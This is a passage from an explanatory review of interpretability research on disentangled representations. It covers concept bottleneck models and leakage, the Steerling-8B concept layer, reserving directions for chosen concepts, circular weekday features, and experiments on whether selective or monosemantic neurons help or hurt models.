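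Because its neurons are known, the model is useful for testing other methods. An SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity found directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the neurons' true output vectors. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole block, reached 0.71.

### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process to see how mixing arises. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192 neurons. For each sparse neuron, they averaged every dense neuron's activity over the inputs that activated that sparse neuron. About 20 dense neurons made up 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity.

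The first number measures spreading and the second measures mixing. The second is eight times the first (20 × 8 = 160) because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one. One dense neuron combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again" after "together", and expressions of time. Concepts that often occurred together also tended to share dense neurons.

The figure of 20 may be somewhat too high, since seven other sparse neurons are usually active at the same time and add their own effects to the averages. In a separate check, the dense neurons' weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons they combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This is good evidence that fitting many rare concepts into fewer neurons produces both spreading and mixing. It doesn't establish that ordinary language models are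 compressed versions of sparse ones, because this dense layer learned only to imitate a layer that was already sparse.

### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models already use a form of sparsity that takes less computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most of the weights are nonzero, but most go unused for any one token. Korznikov and colleagues point out that these designs already make layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional rise in computation, which might make very sparse activations practical in larger models.

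*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how widely concepts are spread across neurons in such models by using probes limited to k neurons, much as Mueller and colleagues did with SAE features. In dense models, probes with one neuron often did badly and improved as k grew. In the experts, probes with one neuron often did almost as well as probes with many, and the results varied less from concept to concept.

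That is direct evidence of less spreading, though having more neurons to choose from also makes it easier to find one that fits by chance. It is much weaker evidence about mixing, because a neuron can detect a concept accurately and still respond to other things, as Shabalin and Piotrowski showed in a test of two-word phrases that included a mixture-of-experts model. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work, describe the units in these models as still mixed.

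## Training with labelled concepts

With the objectives described so far, researchers still have to work out what each dimension means after training. If they already know which concepts they want, they can instead label the training data and assign each concept a dimension in advance. The impossibility theorem for nonlinear mixtures doesn't rule this out, because it covers only methods that learn without labels. But a dimension can predict its label accurately and still contain a lot of other information.

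### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. One part predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input, such as the colour of a bird's wing or whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. The other predicts the final label, such as the bird's species, from those concept values alone. Training uses two losses:

L = label loss + λ Σⱼ concept lossⱼ

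Each concept loss compares one dimension with its concept label, and λ sets the weight of these losses. Joint training trains the concept predictor and the label predictor together. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains that in independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values and receives estimated ones only at test time.

Koh and colleagues' models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers, and their predictions became substantially more accurate when a person corrected wrongly predicted concepts at test time. If a network predicts concepts only as a side task, correcting them has no effect on the predicted label.

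The label predictor is often linear. It gives class y the score

s_y = Σⱼ w_yj zⱼ

where zⱼ is the value of concept j and w_yj is its weight for that class. If the weights for "cardinal" are 3 for red wings, 1 for a crest and −2 for webbed feet, and the concept values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the concepts contribute 2.7, 0.8 and −0.2 to a score of 3.3. The split is exact, and the input affects the score only through these values, so the concepts are used and not merely decodable. Whether the explanation is right then depends on whether the dimension called "red wings" represents red wings and nothing else.

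### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's dimension carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a bottleneck's only concept is "positive", but the label to predict is whether a sentence is formal. For positive sentences, the concept predictor outputs 0.99 if the sentence is formal and 0.90 if it is informal, and both count as a correct "yes". A readout with weight 50 and a constant of −47.25 turns these values into scores of 2.25 and −2.25, predicting formality with about 90% confidence, but the explanation would attribute that prediction to positivity.

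Joint training encourages leakage because the label loss also adjusts the concept predictor. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". Leakage doesn't make the model less accurate, so it is easy to miss.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used attribution methods to look for the parts of the input that determined each concept's value, and found that those parts didn't correspond to anything meaningful. This result is worrying, although attribution methods can themselves mislead.

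To measure leakage, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how informative each predicted concept is about the label and subtracts the same figure for the true concept. The score was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the prediction depends on the concepts. These figures come from a single training run per design.

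One remedy is to round the concept values to 0 or 1 before predicting the label, as in the hard bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example above, 0.90 and 0.99 would both become 1, and the readout could no longer detect formality. Rounding can reduce accuracy if the listed concepts don't determine the label. Some models therefore let extra information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that such models can become much less accurate when restricted to the bottleneck, and counts the bypass as a route for leakage.

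### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

More concept labels don't necessarily prevent leakage. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with handwritten digits. They trained a bottleneck on 4s and 5s only, with one fully labelled concept for each, and then used the two concept values to sort the other eight digits into even and odd. Perfect detectors would output "no" twice for all of these digits, so the sorting should do no better than chance. They measured leakage as

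2 · |accuracy − ½|

The bottleneck scored about 28%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%.

Marconato and colleagues attribute this to a change in the data. The training pictures never included the other digits, so the labels did not constrain how the two dimensions respond to them. Their remedy, GlanceNet, is a VAE with labelled latents for the concepts and, where needed, extra latents that only help reconstruct the picture. It also learns a typical point for each class. At test time, it rejects a picture that lies too far from all of these points or that the decoder reconstructs badly, with thresholds that accept 95% of the training pictures.

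GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. The researchers gave rejected pictures a random label, and leakage fell to about 2%, compared with about 30% for the same kind of network without the rejection step. In a second test, the label depended on a shape's position, which had hardly varied in training. Leakage was 80% for a standard bottleneck, 98% for a GlanceNet without rejection, and negligible for a GlanceNet with rejection.

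So the concept dimensions still carry the extra information, and rejection only keeps the classifier from using it on unfamiliar inputs. Rejection wouldn't help with the basketball team if such pictures were common in the training data. GlanceNets did improve the dimensions in another way, scoring higher than standard bottlenecks on a measure based on D in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar accuracy.

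### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A language model needs a far longer list of concepts than a classifier of birds or digits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

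Because people could not have labelled enough text by hand, Guide Labs used a language model to attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. It then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, including topics and tones. A smaller model learned to apply these concepts and then labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

People looked at words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people scored 3.50, and similar but wrong names scored 2.72. These scores are good evidence that the names make sense, but they don't establish that the labels on individual passages are right. The check on those labels was lenient, because a label counted as correct if the concept was at least minimally present.

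The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final representation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ is the strength of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a vector that the model learns for it. The unknown part û has the same form, with 101,196 further concepts that have no labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score of a possible token y splits in the same way:

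ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the output weights for y. Named concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). In the later stages of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

Each concept has its own dimension in the list of strengths, but not in the representation h. Because h has only 4,096 dimensions for about 135,000 concept vectors, these vectors must overlap, and adding them together puts the concepts back into superposition. Madsen and colleagues' claim that their design sidesteps superposition is therefore true only of the list of strengths.

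### Making the concepts do the work

The sum is exact by definition, because the residual is h minus the other two parts. It would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random. The decomposition becomes useful only if the named concepts are accurate and the residual is small, and the training losses have to bring this about:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens.
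- The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its token-level estimates into the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ).
- The reconstruction loss trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown part doesn't repeat the known part.

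All four have equal weight. Training also randomly drops the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replace the predicted concepts with the true labels during pretraining. Because these labels are fixed, training on the language loss can't make them carry extra information. In a test on a smaller model, reducing the replacements to zero early in training lowered the score for how well concept vectors matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. For Steerling-8B, they replaced every prediction at first, lowered the rate to one half by the midpoint of pretraining and held it there, then gradually reduced it to zero in the next training stage.

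The unknown concepts still need interpreting after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this by looking at the words that each concept's vector promotes most. Naming these concepts is therefore much the same problem as naming SAE features.

### What the concept layer costs

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B was about 11% below their mean. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of tests and five other models averaged 45.4%.

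These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer itself hurts performance, since the models also differ in data, architecture and compute. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer. The loss fell slightly faster with the layer as compute grew, for both diffusion and left-to-right models. One reason is that the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. So the layer doesn't seem to hurt larger models more, although the largest model in this experiment used less than 1/200 of Steerling-8B's compute.

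The residual also limits the loss of accuracy. Madsen and colleagues removed it from a smaller model, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, dropped from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the residual. Steerling-8B therefore shows that a model can be fairly capable with a concept layer and a residual, but not that it can work through concepts alone.

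### Does scale make the representation more disentangled?

Madsen and colleagues report that representations become more disentangled and better aligned with human concepts as models grow. Their evidence is four metrics that Guide Labs designed for its own architecture, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models. The table gives their values for Steerling-8B.

| Metric | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction tuning |
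|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Match between concept vectors and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss of 0.002 looks small because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one passage. If a passage contains ten of these concepts, a model that gives every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would score 0.0027. We need a baseline like this to judge how good 0.002 is.

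Only the independence loss measures disentanglement, and it does so in a much narrower sense than D or C. It compares the whole known part with the whole unknown part, so two named concepts could be mixed together without affecting it. It also uses covariance instead of correlation, so halving the activation values in both parts would cut the loss to a sixteenth without disentangling them. And because the formula divides by the squared width of the layer, placing two equally mixed but unrelated layers side by side would halve the loss. Some of its improvement with model size may therefore be an artefact of the formula.

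More training didn't reliably help either. The independence loss stayed low for most of Steerling-8B's pretraining, rose sharply in the final third, and rose again with instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues attribute the first rise to masking too many tokens and relying more on predicted concepts. Whether Steerling-8B fits the trend depends on how the trend is extrapolated. A fit to compute alone predicted a loss of 2.16, while a fit to parameters and data separately predicted 0.62.

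Concept contribution is the average of

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

This measure counts named and unnamed concepts alike, so a value of 0.89 could come mostly from concepts that nobody has labelled. Its absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the known part adds 5 to a token's score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 0.91, even though the known and unknown parts cancel and the final score of 1 equals the residual.

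The match between vectors and names is the strongest of the four results, because no loss trains it directly. A language model rates how well each concept's name fits the tokens its vector promotes. The average rating, near 3.8 out of 5, suggests that most of the vectors are at least related to their names, but it doesn't rule out that a concept's strength also carries other information.

### What the guarantee covers

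The model had a built-in vector for every concept but still wasn't easy to steer. After pretraining, Madsen and colleagues added concept vectors to the model's hidden layers and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. The steered text expressed the target concept better than prompted text did (1.07 against 0.91), but its quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

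They then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the two steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06. These tests didn't measure steering's side effects on other concepts, which were the main problem in Mueller and colleagues' experiments with SAEs.

The exact split of the output also covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that "sports" added 2 to a word's score, but not how the 32 transformer layers beneath produced "sports". Those layers may be as entangled as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't extend to individual neurons or attention heads. To trace an output back to the input, they use integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline, which is sensible because the model learned during training to treat that token as missing information.

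Leakage can also make an exact explanation misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculated effect of changing the concept would still be correct, but the name "sports" would describe only part of what the concept encodes.

### Reserving a place for a few concepts

Developers don't need to label a trillion tokens if they care about only a few concepts, such as dangerous knowledge they may want to remove. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) reserves directions for chosen concepts and lets training determine how everything else is represented.

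They tested this on a small autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five dimensions and scales every representation ẑ to length 1. Labelled examples of red add the loss

1 − ẑ·v

where v is the first axis. This loss is zero when the example points exactly along that axis. Another term pushes representations apart if they are nearly identical. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had a label for red, and the researchers deliberately made the labels noisy. For concepts such as hue, which runs in a circle, the method can reserve several dimensions instead of one.

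Removing the red direction from the representation after training raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 that would result from turning pure red into middle grey. Lime, purple, cyan and the greys were unaffected.

Permanently deleting the red dimension, by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, also ruined cyan. Training had not kept other colours out of that dimension, and cyan, as the opposite of red, probably occupied its negative end, much as two concepts shared one neuron in the earlier example of x₁ − x₂. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore added terms that push *all* samples away from the reserved dimension, strongly at first and more weakly later, when training moves the labelled reds into it. In the new model, deletion raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the other tested colours intact. For comparison, replacing red with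 a random colour would give an average error of ⅓.

These figures come from the most selective of the best models among 60 runs, but removing the red direction worked consistently in the simpler design. A follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, says the most pressing next step is to try the method on transformers. In a transformer, a concept might bypass its reserved place through residual connections or attention to other tokens that carry it. The effect of anchoring many concepts at once is also unknown. Even if anchoring works, it leaves the rest of the representation as entangled as before, so it is better suited to controlling a few concepts than to explaining whole outputs.

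### When the labels are correlated

Cyan's damage shows why someone might want a dimension to carry only one concept. But if the labels are correlated, making dimensions exclusive necessarily reduces their alignment with the labels. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) prove this in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* for linear changes of a representation that has one dimension per label. They measure alignment as the sum of the correlations between each dimension and its own label.

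For the earlier photographs of cows and grass, the table gives the best possible alignment under different requirements. The values apply when each label is 1 or −1 equally often, the two labels have a correlation of 0.8, and the representation contains both labels perfectly.

| Requirement | Correlation with own label | Correlation with other label | Correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
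| None | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Halfway to uncorrelated dimensions | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated dimensions | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each dimension correlates only with its own label | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

By the theorem, alignment never increases from one row to the next, whatever the correlations. In this example, the rows are equal only if the labels are uncorrelated.

In the last row, the "cow" dimension is (cow − 0.8 × grass)/0.6, which is the part of "cow" that grass doesn't predict. A cow on bare ground gets a value of 3, while a cow on grass gets 0.33. Reading this dimension as "cow" would therefore underestimate the concept's value for most of the cows in the collection. The unconstrained dimension gives both cows a value of 1, so it is better for reading the concept, even though it is strongly correlated with grass.

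The halfway row uses Łazęcka and Szczurek's adjustable setting for compromising between alignment and independence. Here it removes almost half of the correlation between the dimensions and reduces alignment by only 3%. The theorem doesn't directly cover Steerling-8B, but a similar conflict probably arises there between named and unnamed concepts that occur together. The independence loss adjusts only the unknown part, so the named concepts should keep their alignment while the unnamed concepts lose whatever they share with the named ones.

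## Whether one concept per dimension is the right goal

There are three reasons to doubt the strict goal of one concept per dimension. Many concepts don't fit on a single axis, such as hue, for which Fraser and Wielopolski's anchoring method can reserve several dimensions. Layers also have too few axes to give every concept its own, and some computations are easier with mixed dimensions. Separate dimensions could make a network easier to explain without making it more accurate, or more accurate without making it easier to explain, and most experiments have measured only accuracy.

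### Days on a circle

The best-known example in language models is the day of the week. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), the first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A single axis that numbers the days from 0 to 6 can distinguish them, but it puts Sunday six steps from Monday, although the two are neighbours. On the circle, moving forward two days is always a turn of 103 degrees.

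Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They grouped SAE features with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months formed circles in some of these reconstructions. The researchers found few such features, and could not tell whether few exist or their search missed others.

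To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the model's representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

The circle therefore encodes the day, but the model may not use it to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the representation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the expected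 sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month.

These results are compatible because the two groups intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the representation at the word that names the day, while Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the last word of the question. There the model represents the sum by its position in several cycles, including cycles of 2, 5 and 10. The cycle of 10 tracks the sum's last digit and needs two dimensions. So this computation uses circles, although not the circle of months that a person would expect.

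### A ring or seven separate states

There is less reason to represent the days of the week as a circle if the positions between them mean nothing. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the measurement in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

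Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. After sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation moved towards the centre of the ring, mostly staying in line with one of the two days, rather than into the gap between them.

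Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation steadily around the ring in an early layer. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as expected from seven separate states. The output scores of the weekday words explain part of this pattern, but some of it remained without them.

If the days are seven states, a wider layer could give each its own on-off dimension without losing any intermediate values. That would use seven dimensions instead of two and put every pair of days equally far apart, so the order of the week would have to be stored elsewhere. The weekdays are so far a weaker objection to the strict goal than they first seemed. But they are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, to later work.

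### Curved concepts and limited width

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined several continuous concepts in the same model. Ages, temperatures and colours lay along smooth curves or surfaces, and moving along these changed the model's output gradually. Some caution is needed, because Gupta and colleagues found that steering can look smooth near the output even when the same movement in an early layer has stepwise effects.

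An SAE can represent such a curve with a small group of features that are active together and span the whole curve, or it can tile the curve with features that each respond to a short stretch, such as temperatures near freezing. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two, with many overlapping features, so a person who reads one feature sees only a fragment of the concept. They suggest that this also explains why SAEs trained from different random starts learn different features, since a curve can be tiled in many ways. Tiling can't explain every failure of SAEs, because Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data contained only straight directions, and most types of SAE still missed nearly all of them.

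Tiling comes close to one concept per dimension if "near freezing" counts as a concept, but it multiplies the number of concepts. Layers already have fewer dimensions than concepts to store, which is why superposition arises. The strict goal is therefore realistic only for a very long list of concepts, such as Steerling-8B's list of concept strengths, or for a wide sparse layer, which takes a lot of compute to train.

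A looser goal is to give each concept its own subspace, with as many dimensions as it needs. Attribution still works, because the credit for a whole subspace doesn't depend on the choice of axes inside it. The weekdays would get one score for their plane, and nobody would have to interpret its two coordinates separately.

### What mixed dimensions can compute

Mixed dimensions also have an advantage. Let a be 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and let b be 1 for formal sentences and −1 for informal ones. Suppose the next layer has to detect sentences that are positive or formal but not both, a function called exclusive-or. A linear readout computes w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero.

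| a | b | Correct answer | Score from a and b | Score −ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + c | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | w₁ − w₂ + c | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −w₁ + w₂ + c | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −w₁ − w₂ + c | −1 |

The two scores that should be positive add up to 2c, and so do the two that should not. No choice of weights can make one sum positive and the other negative, so two separate dimensions are not enough. A third dimension that stores the product ab solves the problem, because the readout can give it a weight of −1 and the other two a weight of 0.

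A linear readout of two concepts, a and b, can compute 14 of their 16 possible yes-or-no functions. Adding a dimension for the product ab makes all 16 possible. With three concepts, one dimension per concept allows only 104 of 256 functions, and computing all 256 takes four more dimensions, one for each of the three pairs and one for the triple. The number of dimensions needed to compute all possible functions roughly doubles with each added concept, and ten concepts need 1,023.

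Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of several variables. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task and concluded that neurons with varied, nonlinear mixed responses greatly increase the number of functions that a simple readout can compute.

Mixing helps only if it is nonlinear. The rotated code from the first section doesn't help, because any linear readout of it is also a linear readout of a and b. The two ReLU neurons max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b) can help, because their sum is 2 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ.

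The exclusive-or argument also doesn't require every dimension to be mixed. A network can keep a and b in their own dimensions and add ab as a third. A linear probe for either concept gives the third dimension no weight, so the disentanglement and completeness scores both stay at 1. The network could also compute ab one layer later. Exclusive-or is therefore a good reason to expect mixed neurons somewhere in a network, but it is still reasonable to aim for readable dimensions elsewhere.

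### Rewarding and penalising selective neurons

How much accuracy depends on selective neurons is a matter for experiment. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers with a reward or penalty for class selectivity. They defined the selectivity of a neuron as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Training minimises

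classification loss − α · average selectivity

so a negative α discourages selective neurons and a positive α encourages them.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing selectivity further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to about its original level. On CIFAR-10, a different network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy much more. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest reward reduced accuracy, and an α of 5 reduced it to about 25%.

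A network could avoid the penalty on selectivity by rotating its selective directions away from the neuron axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the linear combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. So the penalty mostly removed selectivity rather than moving it to other directions.

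These experiments are careful, but they reward neurons for responding to a single class, and a class is not the same as a concept. Suppose four of ten classes are furry animals. A neuron that responds equally to those four and to nothing else represents one concept, fur, but its selectivity is only 0.5, compared with 1 for a neuron that responds only to cats. The reward would push the fur neuron towards responding to just one of the animals. It also didn't make activity sparse, since most neurons were still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had dropped. Non-negative contrastive learning, which produces sparse activity, slightly improved accuracy. The experiments are therefore evidence against forcing neurons to represent classes, but only indirect evidence against giving each concept its own dimension.

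The evidence on robustness is mixed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos report a follow-up in which networks with less selective neurons were more robust to naturally corrupted pictures but less robust to pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

### Encourage or inhibit?

There was a similar dispute about larger models. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposed that large networks perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. One piece of evidence was that disabling a neuron for French raised the loss on French text less in larger language models than in smaller ones. But the smaller increase could also be due to redundancy, since a larger model may have several neurons that each respond only to French.

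Wang and colleagues treat a neuron as monosemantic on an input if its activation is unusually far from its average. During fine-tuning, they replaced the most extreme activation with the neuron's average and reversed its gradient, so that training would make the neuron respond less. The method raised the average score of BERT, an early language model, from 79.6 to 80.2 on the GLUE language tests, but made no difference for the largest of three image classifiers.

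The link between these gains and monosemanticity is weak. The measure doesn't capture whether the inputs that excite a neuron have anything in common. A simpler version of the method also raised BERT's average slightly, to 79.8, even though it strengthens monosemantic neurons according to the researchers' analysis.

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. They found no consistent relationship between a model's size and their estimates of how monosemantic its neurons were. They then added a penalty on correlated activations to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. GPT-3.5 judged whether the outputs met criteria such as not being toxic. For the base Llama 2 7B model, the share of acceptable outputs on the toxicity test rose from 44% to 56%.

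| Change to training | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise class selectivity | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Strongly reward class selectivity | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 51.6% | about 25% |
| Inhibit monosemantic neurons | GLUE average, BERT | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Inhibit monosemantic neurons | ImageNet, Swin-B | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Decorrelate activations | Toxicity, Llama 2 7B base | 44% | 56% |
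| Decorrelate activations | Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 56% | 57% |

The gains from decorrelation are large in some cases, but we can learn little from them about single neurons. Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. Like the usual contrastive losses, this measure doesn't change when the activations are rotated, so it is the same for a code with one concept per dimension and a rotated version of that code. They also tried a penalty on the sum of absolute activations, which does depend on the axes. Compared with ordinary DPO, this penalty raised the toxicity score for two models and lowered it for the third.

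Neither side measured how many concepts each neuron represented, so the dispute is largely about two training techniques that happened to help. It gives no good reason to think that interpretable dimensions improve or harm a language model.

### Whether people understand the network better

The main argument for giving each concept its own dimension is that it makes a network easier to explain. Testing this requires experiments with people, which researchers often skip. In their 2020 critique, Leavitt and Morcos describe two such experiments on heat maps that highlight the important parts of an input. In one, the maps didn't help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures, and in the other they helped only weakly. Neither experiment involved disentangled dimensions, but both show that an explanation can look sensible and still do little to help people predict what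 a network will do.

Another kind of test measures whether people can predict a single neuron's behaviour. Klindt and colleagues describe a large experiment from 2023 in which participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it. Participants then had to choose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. The experiment cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues used an automatic measure of picture similarity instead of human participants.

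By this measure, the cluster directions described earlier were easier to predict than neurons, even for pictures that activated them less strongly. The advantage was largest for colour and smaller for object categories. But the participants had judged only neurons, so nobody had tested whether people found the cluster directions easier to understand. The automatic measure also agreed only moderately with people, scoring at most 0.71 where chance is 0.5, and less in later layers.

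Ross and colleagues tested disentangled representations more directly in 2021. They asked people to adjust the dimensions of a generative model, which turns a list of numbers into an output such as a picture, until the output matched a target. On artificial data, people's performance on this task distinguished disentangled models from entangled ones much more reliably than the other tests the researchers tried. This is good evidence that people find separate dimensions easier to understand and control, at least in small models.

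It doesn't establish that they would understand a classifier's or a language model's decisions better. Testing that would require comparing two networks of similar accuracy, one disentangled and one not, and measuring how well people predict each network's outputs from explanations of the same length. None of these studies made that comparison.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Supporters have also expected disentangled networks to generalise better. A network that has seen red circles, blue circles and blue squares might handle a red square, because it has one dimension for colour and another for shape.

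In 2021 Montero and colleagues tested this by training VAEs on simple pictures that left out certain combinations of features. No matter how disentangled their latents were, the models reconstructed the missing combinations poorly unless these were easy variations on the training pictures. The result was the same when they skipped the encoder and gave the decoder perfectly disentangled values.

That last test suggests the reason. With a clean code, the decoder has received both "red" and "square" in training, but never together. If it added a red part to a square part, it would still draw the right picture. But real decoders are nonlinear, and training doesn't determine what they do with combinations that never occurred.

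Schott and colleagues found the same weakness more widely that year. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, with and without labels, and tested them on new combinations and values of familiar factors. All the approaches struggled, and they did worse on more realistic pictures. But when only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the models could still infer the others fairly well. Separate dimensions may therefore help keep an error in one factor from affecting the others.

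More recent work tends to relax the goal of one concept per dimension. In *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite the finding that highly disentangled models fail on unseen combinations. They also argue that single dimensions suit artistic pictures badly because style and content interact. They train a reversible network that merges the content of one picture with the style of another, and separates them when run backwards. Content and style each get a whole vector instead of a single dimension, and an extra loss groups pictures that share content or style.

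Li and colleagues report that this retrieves pictures with matching content or style more accurately than earlier methods and works better on unfamiliar data. If so, a network can benefit from keeping concepts apart without giving each its own dimension. A person would still have to work out what the dimensions inside each vector represent.
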